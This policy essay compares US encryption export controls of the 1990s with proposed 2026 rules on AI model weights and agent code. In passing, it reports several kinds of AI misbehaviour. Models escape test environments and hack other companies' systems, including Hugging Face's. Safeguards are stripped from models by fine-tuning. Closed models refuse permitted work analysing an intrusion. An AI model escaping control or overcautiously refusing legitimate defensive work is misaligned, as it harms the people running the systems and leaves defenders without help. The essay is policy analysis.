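# US Encryption Export Controls and the Clipper Chip in the 1990s, and What They Suggest About Banning AI Model Weights and Agent Code

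## Strong encryption and the export rules of 1976 to 2000

In the 1990s the United States government regulated the export of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Strong encryption has too many possible keys for any available computer to try them all. A company needed a licence to sell it abroad, and a programmer who put it on the internet risked prosecution. Federal prosecutors investigated Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, and researchers sued for the right to publish their code. The government also promoted Clipper, an encryption chip that let officials recover the key to any conversation it encrypted. By 2000 the government had abandoned most of these policies. People now regularly cite them in disputes over whether governments should restrict the publication of AI models and the software that lets them act. The comparison depends a good deal on what the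 old rules covered and how they worked.

### Keys and key length

Encryption turns a readable message (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext) using a fixed procedure (the algorithm) and a secret value (the key). A very simple algorithm shifts every letter some number of places down the alphabet, and the key is that number. With a key of 3, "attack" becomes "dwwdfn", and a recipient who knows the key shifts the letters back. An eavesdropper who knows the algorithm but not the key can try all 25 shifts until one produces English. Against a good modern algorithm, an eavesdropper has no method much better than trying every key, even when the algorithm is public, so its strength depends on the number of possible keys.

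Computers store a key as a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each added bit doubles the time needed to try them all. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A machine that tests one million keys a second would take about 1.1 million seconds, or 12.7 days, to try every one.

| Key length | Possible keys | One machine, a million keys a second | A million such machines |
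|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12.7 days | 1.1 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | about 2,280 years | 20 hours |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 1.1 × 10^25 years | about 1.1 × 10^19 years |

These times are for searching every key; on average, the right key turns up halfway through. A hobbyist with one such machine could not find a 56-bit key in practice, but an organisation that can pay for a great many machines could. Spending more does not make a 128-bit search feasible, since even the million machines would need several hundred million times the age of the universe.

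A single computer at the time could test close to a million keys a second. *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a National Research Council study ordered by Congress, describes how a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used one $83,000 graphics computer to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in January 1996. It took eight days. The machine tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to test every possible key. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA had broken a similar message, a dummy order to Netscape's online shop, with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers.

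In the early 1970s, IBM developed a cipher with a 128-bit key. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, IBM offered a version with a 56-bit key. The government adopted that version in 1977 as the American civilian standard, called the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

All these ciphers use the same key for locking and unlocking, so two people who have never met must somehow agree on a key while others listen. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman solved this problem in 1975 and 1976. Van Oorschot's *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* credits their work with changing how people secure their communications. In a small example, Ann and Ben openly agree on two numbers, 23 and 5. Ann secretly picks 7, raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, 17. Ben secretly picks 3, does the same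 and sends back 10. Ann then raises 10 to the 7th power, Ben raises 17 to the 3rd power, and each divides by 23 and takes the remainder. Both get 14, which neither has sent. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10, and to find the 14 must work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 17. That takes a moment with numbers this small, but nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to do it in a useful time when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

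Public-key encryption uses the same kind of one-way arithmetic. Each user has a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. In practice, software uses the public-key method to agree on a short secret key, then encrypts the message with an ordinary cipher. Public keys have to be longer than secret keys because an attacker can try to solve the underlying arithmetic instead of trying every key. Diffie and Susan Landau, then colleagues at Sun Microsystems, judged a 64-bit secret key about as strong as a public key of roughly 650 bits. Their 2000 paper, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describes public-key cryptography as the technology beneath the security of internet commerce.

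### How an arms law reached software

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 lets the president control the export of "defense articles" and draw up a list of them, the US Munitions List. The State Department administers the list through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The law allows the list to include items other than weapons. Its entry on cryptography covered systems, equipment, circuits and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", so a program with that capability was covered regardless of who wrote it or why.

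The ITAR also covered "technical data", or information about how to make and use the listed items. The National Research Council explained that a cryptographic algorithm in prose or equations counted as technical data, while the same algorithm in source or object code counted as a product. Source code is the human-readable text that programmers write in a language such as C, and a program called a compiler translates it into object code that a computer can run. The State Department treated source code more strictly than object code. When it released a program from the Munitions List, it usually released only the object code, which a buyer cannot easily modify.

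A firm that wanted to sell an encryption product abroad could ask the State Department for a ruling, known as commodity jurisdiction, that the product belonged under the Commerce Department's milder rules. Otherwise it applied to the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls for a licence that named the product, the foreign recipient and the permitted uses. The NSA judged the export's effect on national security, and vendors commonly believed it made the real decision. The State Department could still refuse or delay an export that the NSA was willing to allow. The department held up one US bank's encryption for a branch in China because of that country's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

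The State Department had no deadline for deciding on applications, it did not have to consider whether foreign firms already sold the same thing, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The department was more lenient in some cases. It exempted products that served only for banking, at any key length, and generally licensed stronger encryption for banks' internal use and for the foreign operations of US companies. But it had not written this licensing practice into the regulations, and would-be users told the National Research Council that they often did not receive the licences.

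Under the *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, disclosing technical data to a foreigner counted as exporting it, even if both people were in the United States. In 1980 the State Department warned the public that academic talks and informal discussions needed its prior approval if they disclosed cryptologic technical data to foreign nationals. The requirement did not cover basic theory or publication within the United States. Earlier, an NSA employee had unofficially told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a conference presentation on public-key cryptography by Hellman and other Stanford researchers could violate export law. According to an appendix to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the presentation went ahead after the university's lawyers reviewed the matter. The council found that universities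 and companies were still unsure in 1996 whether they could lawfully teach cryptography to foreign graduate students or give away encryption software over the internet. It added that the government seldom enforced these provisions.

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods with both civilian and military uses. They too treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. But they also contain a broad exemption, the published exclusion, which puts most software entirely outside the EAR once it is published. The exclusion applies to software and information that anyone can get free, or for no more than the cost of copying and distribution.

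### From 40 bits to any length

Until 1983 every export of cryptography needed its own licence from the State Department. Over the next few years the government loosened the rules slightly, chiefly for products that confirm a user's identity or detect tampering without hiding a message's content. The first significant change for products that do hide content came in 1992. Mass-market software could now move to the Commerce Department's list if it used a 40-bit key with either RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software. Diffie and Landau describe the change as a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA, while the NSA's own chronology calls it an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body.

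The product had to prevent users from altering the encryption or lengthening the key, and any public-key exchange had to use numbers of 512 bits or fewer. The State Department sent the vendor a key and some test data, and the vendor had to return the correct ciphertext to show that the product worked as described. These terms appeared in a department newsletter rather than the Federal Register, so the department could change them without asking for public comment. The National Research Council looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit, found none and supposed that it was a political compromise. Diffie and Landau estimated that a personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in a month or so. American firms sold this "export-grade" encryption abroad for most of the decade.

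The larger change came at the end of 1996. President Clinton signed an executive order on November 15, and the State and Commerce Departments published matching rules on December 30. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed all cryptography from the Munitions List except items designed or adapted for military use. The removed items came under the Commerce Department's control, and the State Department stated that the transfer did not decontrol any of them. The staff who handled the licences also moved to Commerce, and the Justice Department gained a say in licensing.

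The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) set out the Commerce Department's terms. Firms could export 56-bit products for two years, until December 31, 1998, if they promised to work on key recovery, a design that lets officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's cooperation or knowledge. (The Clipper chip had been an earlier attempt to provide such access.) A manufacturer had to file a plan covering its research, its marketing and how soon it would name someone to hold the keys. The permission lapsed every six months unless the bureau was satisfied that the firm had met its own milestones. Firms could export products that already had key recovery, with keys of any length, to any country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and Sudan.

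After the move to Commerce, the bureau did not apply the EAR's usual exclusion for published software to encryption software transferred from the Munitions List. Such software stayed under the EAR even when it was publicly available, and the exemptions for university teaching and fundamental research did not apply to it either. The bureau said it controlled the software for its "functional capacity" to encrypt, not for any ideas the code might convey. The president also set aside the provisions that let exporters point to equivalent products on sale abroad.

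Under the same rule, anyone who put encryption software on a website that people abroad could reach had exported it, unless the site checked that each requesting computer was inside the United States, warned the recipient about the export rules and obtained an acknowledgement. A printed book of source code remained free of control, though the same code on a diskette was controlled, and the bureau reserved the option of controlling print that a scanner could read. A transfer of encryption source code or object code inside the country counted as an export only if the recipient was an embassy or affiliate of a foreign country. The ordinary deemed-export rule still applied to encryption technology, meaning the know-how.

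Officials now had 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the president, but no time limit applied after a referral. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit noted this in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), an opinion in one of the researchers' lawsuits. The court later withdrew the opinion.

The key recovery condition did not last its full two years. In May 1997 the Commerce Department agreed to approve products of any key length for financial transactions. In September 1998 the administration announced that 56-bit products could go to all but embargoed destinations after a single review, without exporters having to promise key recovery. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a briefing for Congress last updated in January 2001, the same policy allowed keys of any length for foreign subsidiaries of US companies, for insurers and health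 organisations and, with some limits, for online merchants. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) put the policy into regulations on December 31.

A year later, after long pressure from the software industry and in Congress, the government largely stopped restricting exports by key length. Vice President Al Gore announced the change on September 16, 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect on January 14, 2000. Once the bureau had reviewed a product, or 30 days had passed without a response, a firm could sell encryption of any strength to any foreign customer other than a government. Firms could also sell governments "retail" products, roughly those that sold widely and needed little support from the maker. Exports to the seven barred countries remained prohibited.

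Source code that the public could freely use needed no review. The author only had to send the bureau the web address or a copy of the code by the time it went online, and could do so by email. This covered most open-source software, which is shared as source code for others to use and change. The bureau also stated that posting such code where anyone could download it would not by itself count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden destination. Encryption thus regained much of the freedom that the published exclusion gives other software, but through a licence exception that required notification, and the code remained subject to the EAR. In October 2000, further rules dropped the distinction between government and private customers for the European Union and eight other countries.

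### Open weights, hosted models and agent programs

The AI counterpart of encryption code is the model, which consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture lays down the sequence of calculations, and the weights are numbers, often many billions of them, set during training. The weights fit in files that a person can copy like any others. A developer who releases *open weights* lets anyone download those files and run the model on their own hardware. With a *hosted model*, the files stay on the provider's computers. Users send requests over the internet and get answers, and the provider can refuse a customer or switch the service off.

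An *agent program* is ordinary software that lets a model act in steps. It sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It then carries out the action specified in the model's reply, sends back the result, and repeats the process until the task is done. The program contains no weights, and it can call a hosted model or one on the user's own machine. Programmers write and share agent programs as source code, as they did with encryption software.

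People compare open weights and agent programs to encryption in the 1990s because in both cases a government might want to control a file that anyone can publish by uploading it and that works wherever it is copied. The legal framework is also largely the same. The EAR still govern American exports of civilian technology, so a proposal to restrict the release of weights or agent code raises questions that officials had to answer for encryption in 1996: whether posting a file online is an export, whether a file that is already public can stay under control, and what a developer may show to a foreign colleague.

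## The case for controlling code

Officials who defended the export controls knew that by the mid-1990s anyone who could download a file could get strong encryption free. They worried less about what an expert could find than about what came built into ordinary phones and computers, so they thought the controls could succeed even if some people got around them. People who now want the government to approve AI models before release worry instead that nobody can take back a published model.

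### Delay and defaults

Intelligence agencies collect foreign communications in bulk and learn most from the messages they can read easily. In the early 1990s most calls, faxes and emails were unencrypted, so an agency could search them by computer for a name or phone number and pass the few of interest to an analyst. Encryption interferes with this search because the agency has to decrypt a message before it can tell whether it is of interest.

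Key length determines how much computing that search takes. If every message has its own 40-bit key, an agency with a million machines, each testing a million keys a second, can decrypt about 157,000 messages a day. With 56-bit keys, it can decrypt two or three. The agency could still read messages from a few chosen targets, but could no longer search traffic for new targets.

How much traffic stays readable then depends on what people use by default. Suppose that ten of every hundred targets would take the trouble to install a strong encryption program, while the other ninety use whatever their software includes. A control that fails against all ten still keeps the other ninety's traffic readable. Encryption also needs compatible equipment at both ends. If one person in ten has it and people talk to one another at random, it protects only one conversation in a hundred. Conspirators do not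 choose their contacts at random and can all install the same program, but their conversations with banks, suppliers and relatives stay readable until strong encryption is standard.

The National Research Council's 1996 study gave delay as one of the two main purposes of the export controls. The other was to watch and influence the industry, since firms applying for a licence had to show the government what they were building. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose much of their access in the long run, but wanted to slow the loss. If strong encryption would have become standard in 1995 without controls and became standard in 2000 with them, the agencies gained five years of readable traffic, even if many enthusiasts had strong encryption programs in the meantime. Outsiders could not check the size of that gain because the agencies kept secret whose messages they could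 read. Whether the controls caused such a delay is a separate question.

### Wiretaps at home

The police also depended on being able to understand what they intercepted. A court order lets officers tap a suspect's phone, but they hear only noise if the phone encrypts the call and nobody else can recover the key. The export rules left Americans free to use any encryption at home, so the FBI wanted strong encryption that officials could decrypt. Clipper was the first attempt at this. In return, buyers got a cipher that the NSA vouched for, which was useful because few banks or law firms could judge a cipher's strength for themselves.

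Critics replied that criminals would simply buy something else. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, answered them in a June 1994 essay for *Wired*. He argued that criminals could already get encryption, but few had the money and discipline to equip a whole gang with it. The danger, in his view, was that cheap phones and fax machines would all encrypt automatically and work with one another, which would protect criminals without any effort on their part. If banks, companies and government agencies bought Clipper products instead, a criminal who wanted to shut out the police would still need special equipment, and it would not work with other people's phones. By this reasoning, Clipper could succeed without criminals choosing it, as long as it became the standard before unreadable encryption did.

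Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was Clipper's best-known academic supporter. In a February 1994 *Newsday* article, quoted on the MIT course page *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, she wrote that it "would be folly" to put communications beyond the reach of lawful interception in a world "threatened by international organized crime, terrorism, and rogue governments".

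Louis Freeh, who directed the FBI from 1993 to 2001, pressed the same view on Congress for years. In July 1997, after Clipper had failed, Freeh told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the spread of encryption without key recovery would eventually cripple the fight against crime and terrorism. Freeh presented key recovery as a way to preserve court-approved wiretaps rather than gain a new power. The testimony cited the case of Ramzi Yousef, whose laptop held encrypted files about a plot to blow up 11 American airliners. The case is good evidence that terrorists used encryption but weaker evidence for the argument about defaults, since Yousef had made a deliberate effort to encrypt those files and a rule about mass-market products might have made no difference.

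### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the control that the provider of a hosted model keeps. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models come with "no undo button", because anyone can copy the files and pass them on indefinitely. They then extend the argument to the safeguards inside the model.

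Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack. That training changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights can change them again. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples, and it costs little. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often failed to detect the change. Licence terms are a weak substitute for these safeguards. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use.

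Once one person strips the safeguards from a model and shares the result, attackers who could not have done this themselves can download it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, offers thousands of these "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions. That number shows that people remove safeguards easily and often, but not how much harm they have done with the altered models. The three acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse. They argued that a government that waits for proof of harm will get it only after the weights are public.

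Supporters of controls use OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to show why they do not want to leave the decision to release a model to its developer. OpenAI postponed the release in July 2025 for more safety tests. It fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks, to see how dangerous others could make it, and concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. It then released the weights, and hundreds of versions stripped of their safeguards followed. Within weeks, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's test was more careful than most, but it measured the added danger against existing models, and each release raises that baseline and so makes the next release easier to justify.

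The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber abilities by four to seven months (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If that gap holds, within a year anyone will be able to download a model with the hacking abilities that companies now restrict with filters. Hedlin, however, concludes that the United States should build safer open-weight models.

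### Who wants approval before release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel do not propose a ban either. They want conditions that tighten as models become more capable. Developers would publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. For some future models, only verified users with an approved purpose would get the weights.

The proposal in Congress closest to a licence is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced on December 3, 2026. In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff promised oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the bill as a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. They compare it with two House proposals; all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department,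 and none would override stronger state laws. An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would give the regulatory role to the Energy Department, but none of the four proposals is law.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the model | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent verification organisations | The government must approve each advanced model |
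| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | An Energy Department programme | The developer must be complying with the programme |

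Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would forbid a developer to deploy a covered model, "including open-source release", unless the developer was complying. On request, the developer would have to hand over code, training data and weights for evaluation. The bill would cover only models trained with a very large amount of computing power, and the Energy Secretary could not change that definition without a vote of Congress. Officials would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to everyone on Earth, welcomes that deadline in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

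Hashim, Irwin and Ford say that MONITOR would in effect write the Trump administration's present practice into law. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, gives the example of OpenAI, which showed the government its GPT-5.6 models before launch and, at the government's request, began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners. The administration cleared a wider release in July 2026. A company can release a hosted model in stages because it can add users gradually and stop if something goes wrong. Public release of weights has no such stages, so an approval rule would have to apply before the upload, and withdrawing the licence afterwards would not undo a mistaken approval.

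Supporters of these rules mostly argue from product safety and recent accidents. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares vetting to the checks other products must pass before sale. Sexton concedes that catastrophic harm from AI is still theoretical, but says the abilities that could cause it, especially in hacking, already exist. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, points to Congress's failure to regulate social media and to developers who have lost control of their AI agents. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined more than a dozen other organisations in a letter asking the Senate for binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office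 of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Sara Jacobs objects that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

Those break-outs happened while the developers were running the models. They are a strong reason to test a model before its own developer uses it, as the SAFE AI Act would require. They are less relevant to open weights, where the fear is what strangers will do with a copy.

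Some of the support comes from the AI industry. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent lawmakers a draft law that would let the government block the launch of any model that posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and Masnick (2026), a critic who writes for the site Techdirt, accuses it of only claiming to oppose a ban on such models.

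All these proposals target models. The case for restricting agent programs is weaker, even though nobody can take back a published program either. An agent program can do little harm without a capable model, and if that model is hosted, the provider can still cut off the program's access.

### Reading messages and preventing attacks

Both are arguments for delay. The NSA wanted more years of readable traffic, and supporters of approval for AI models want time to prepare for what the models can do. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel would use that time to strengthen the computer security of power grids and to screen orders for synthetic DNA more strictly. But the time is limited. Hashim, Irwin and Ford complain that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. That is more than twice the longest estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber ability.

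Officials in the 1990s could accept that determined users would get around the encryption controls, because the value lay in everyone else's traffic. With AI weights, determined users are the main danger. The safeguards in a published model are also a default, and they may well stop a casual user who never thinks of removing them. But a single capable attacker might do great damage, and one leaked or stripped copy can supply all the other attackers. Controls on weights therefore have to be much tighter than the encryption controls were, at least until defences catch up.

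Encryption controls and AI approval rules also protect different things. The encryption controls preserved the government's ability to read messages by keeping a protective tool weak or rare, so part of the harm fell on the people whose messages became easier to read. An approval rule for AI models is meant to prevent attacks and accidents that would hurt third parties, and it gives officials no access to anyone's messages. Supporters can also offer a kind of evidence that the NSA could not, because an evaluator can test whether a model is able to break into a computer network before anyone releases it, and can publish the result.

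## The case against controlling code, and the positions in between

Cryptographers, software companies and civil-liberties groups opposed the encryption controls for different reasons. Cryptographers thought that no government could suppress mathematics that had already been published. Software companies feared losing customers to foreign rivals. Civil-liberties groups regarded code as speech and would have objected even to controls that worked perfectly.

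### Mathematics, markets and speech

An encryption algorithm is a piece of mathematics, and by the 1990s anyone could look up the important ones, including DES, which the US government itself had published. A competent programmer in any country could turn a published description into a working program, so banning export of the program only meant that people abroad had to write their own. The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain the knowledge behind them. *Crypto Controls in the USA* (1994), a paper posted to a mailing list, recommended lifting the controls on research, on publication and on any information already public.

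The cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers who wrote privacy software and gave it away, made the point more defiantly. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, which Elon University dates to March 9, 1993, Eric Hughes wrote that "software can't be destroyed" and that nobody can shut down a widely dispersed system. He predicted that cryptography would spread worldwide because laws against it reach only as far as a nation's border.

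Software companies cared more about products than about knowledge. In a demonstration to a House subcommittee, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members included Microsoft, Lotus and Novell, used a laptop to download a DES program from a computer in Germany and encrypt a recording of Mozart. Sending the same program back would have taken one keystroke, but it would have been an export and required a licence.

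Rubinstein (1997), a Microsoft lawyer testifying for the alliance, later supported this point with figures in *Prepared Statement of Ira Rubinstein*. He cited an industry survey that had found 497 foreign encryption products from 28 countries by January 1996, 193 of them using DES. At least half a dozen foreign firms sold add-ons that raised an American browser's encryption from 40 bits to 128. "Is any clearer evidence needed that the genie is out of the bottle?" Rubinstein asked. The survey counted the products on offer but not their customers. Commerce Department officials replied that they had heard predictions of heavy losses since at least 1990 and had not seen them come true.

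The companies had a commercial interest in opposing the controls. American firms held over 70 percent of the world software market, and exports brought in more than half of the industry's revenue. Most firms wanted to ship one version everywhere, so Americans often got the weak encryption too, although no law required it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 1999) argued that the controls also harmed national security because they encouraged foreign competitors to grow.

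Even so, the industry at first asked the government only to loosen the controls. In *Testimony of Robert W. Holleyman* (1995), the alliance's president asked for free export of 56-bit products, and of stronger ones if the customer chose someone to hold a spare key. Customers wanted spare keys for stored files, in case an employee left or forgot a password, but none had asked for a way to recover the keys to messages in transit, which the police needed for wiretaps. By 1997 the alliance was backing a bill to affirm Americans' right to use and sell encryption and to relax the export rules. In *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1997), the House Judiciary Committee recommended that the House pass the bill.

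Civil-liberties groups mainly argued that programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers to run. If source code is speech, then requiring a licence to publish it is a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they publish, and American courts rarely allow those. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein made this claim in the lawsuit that reached the Ninth Circuit. The National Research Council recorded that civil libertarians also feared the controls would give governments unprecedented power to intrude on private life. Neither objection depends on whether foreigners can get the same software elsewhere, and a control that kept every copy at home would strengthen both.

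### Free copies and law-abiding users

Cryptographers and software companies, and often civil-liberties groups as well, relied on one practical argument:

1. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a single copy that gets out can supply everyone who wants it.
2. Equivalent software already exists abroad, where American law does not reach.
3. Law-abiding people and firms will obey an export rule, while criminals and hostile governments will not.
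4. The control therefore deprives law-abiding people and firms of strong encryption and leaves its intended targets almost untouched.

The argument is convincing about people who go looking for strong encryption, but it leaves out the NSA's main concern, the people who used whatever came with their computer. There were probably many of them, since by the industry's own figures American firms kept most of the world market while exporting 40-bit encryption. According to the National Research Council, foreign customers knew the encryption was weak and bought the products for their other features. So even if Rubinstein was right that any foreigner could get strong encryption, the NSA could also be right that most had not done so.

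Opponents reasonably replied that weak encryption exposes those same ordinary users to thieves and industrial spies. But in making this argument, they conceded that the controls had an effect. The dispute is then about whether readable traffic was worth more to the United States than secure traffic.

### The National Research Council's recommendations

Congress requested the National Research Council's study, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, in November 1993, and the Defense and Commerce Departments paid for it. The council appointed a committee of 16 people under Kenneth Dam, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Its members included a retired NSA official, a former attorney general, executives or researchers from AT&T, Citicorp and Digital Equipment, and Martin Hellman, who co-invented public-key cryptography. The committee therefore had sympathisers with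 both the agencies that wanted controls and the firms that wanted to end them.

Thirteen of the members obtained security clearances and saw classified evidence. They concluded that the secrets mattered to particular operations but that the public could debate the policy without knowing them. Their conclusion weakened a common official defence of the controls, which was that critics would change their minds if they knew what the agencies knew.

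The National Research Council recommended that export controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". Products with 56-bit DES should move to the Commerce Department's milder rules, and the permitted strength should rise as computers improved. In return, vendors would confidentially show the government how their products worked, including source code if necessary. Stronger products could be exported quickly to approved companies, which could keep their own keys if they promised to hand over decrypted information in response to a lawful request. The State Department should presume approval, and might lose its power to object if it did not act within, say, 14 days of the NSA's consent. Embargoes on hostile countries would stay in place.

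The council repeated the industry's arguments for relaxing the rules, which were that American firms could not protect what they sent to foreign partners and that foreign rivals might meet the demand for stronger products. It also gave a reason that an intelligence agency could accept. If American products stayed too weak, foreign customers would eventually buy stronger ones from foreign makers, who had no duty to explain their designs to the NSA. The agency would find it easier to spy on foreigners who used American DES than on those who used something better from elsewhere.

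The council recommended keeping some controls because encryption has military uses for which there are few substitutes. It argued that this would limit the damage to intelligence in the short term, let officials see the effects of one relaxation before making another, and "buy time" for the agencies to develop new ways of collecting information. It also proposed encrypting mobile calls only between the handset and the ground station. This would defeat casual eavesdroppers and reduce demand for phones that encrypt the whole call, while the police could still tap calls at the phone company.

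The council opposed any ban on making, selling or using encryption inside the United States. It expected determined users to evade a ban easily, for example by encrypting a message with a foreign program before putting it through an approved device. It was also wary of key escrow, the form of key recovery in which a third party holds a copy of the key. The council advised the government to try escrow on its own communications but not to push it on the public yet. Its main reason was that nobody knew whether customers would want escrow. It also argued that nobody had run such a system on a large scale, that people with the most to hide would get around it, and that an official design could distort a young market.

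The weak point of the export plan was that a limit based on key length needs constant revision. The council expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade. In January 1997, eight months after the study came out, a student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit message in three and a half hours. At that pace a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years, but Rubinstein was already telling Congress that DES appeared "to be wearing thin". By then the administration had adopted the 56-bit limit and made it conditional on a promise to work on key recovery, which the council had not recommended for such products.

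### Open weights and the 2026 letter

Opponents of AI controls have pointed to the encryption precedent. In late 2024, the Center for European Policy Analysis reported that another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, had cited the 1990s rules as a warning about controls on open-source AI. By then, a Commerce Department agency had taken a position close to the National Research Council's. It recommended no restrictions on the open-weight models then available, but wanted the government to keep the ability to impose them later.

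The dispute intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American closed models on several tests at a fraction of the running cost. Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that speculation was growing that the Trump administration would restrict open models. Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on July 24. More than 200 have now signed.

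The signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, universities and small firms use advanced AI without training a model or depending on one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them. They answer that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that many outside researchers can find flaws that a closed company would miss. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

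Hugging Face, the model library, supplied an example that month, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into its systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that the company first asked Anthropic's closed models to help analyse the intrusion, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish studying an attack from launching one. It then got useful help from a version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The difficulty Hugging Face describes is real, although the company is a signatory and its business is built on open models. A closed provider could remove the difficulty by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model, but they would then depend on the provider's permission.

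In the 1990s, the opponents' best argument was that nobody could recall a program after its release, because the strong ciphers were already public. The same fact is a reason to check an AI model before its developer releases it, but once the weights are public, it becomes a reason not to bother with controls. The free-copying argument is therefore much stronger against a ban on using Kimi K3 than against a test that a future model must pass before release.

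Many signatories would profit from open models. Lü (2026) points out in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, Microsoft rents out computers to run them, and Meta can undercut its rivals' subscriptions by giving models away. Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz back start-ups that cannot afford to train their own. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first, and Constantin (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that these sellers of closed models would gain most from a crackdown. But Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp* that OpenAI had signed by July 28. Google signed too, so a company's main product does not reliably predict its position.

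### Controlling a model or a capability

R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, also from July 2026, applies the claim about foreign equivalents to AI, arguing that the government can restrict access to a particular model but not to its capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, which had found hundreds of security flaws in the Firefox browser, to a small group of organisations. Within weeks the security firms Vidoc and Aisle obtained comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel.

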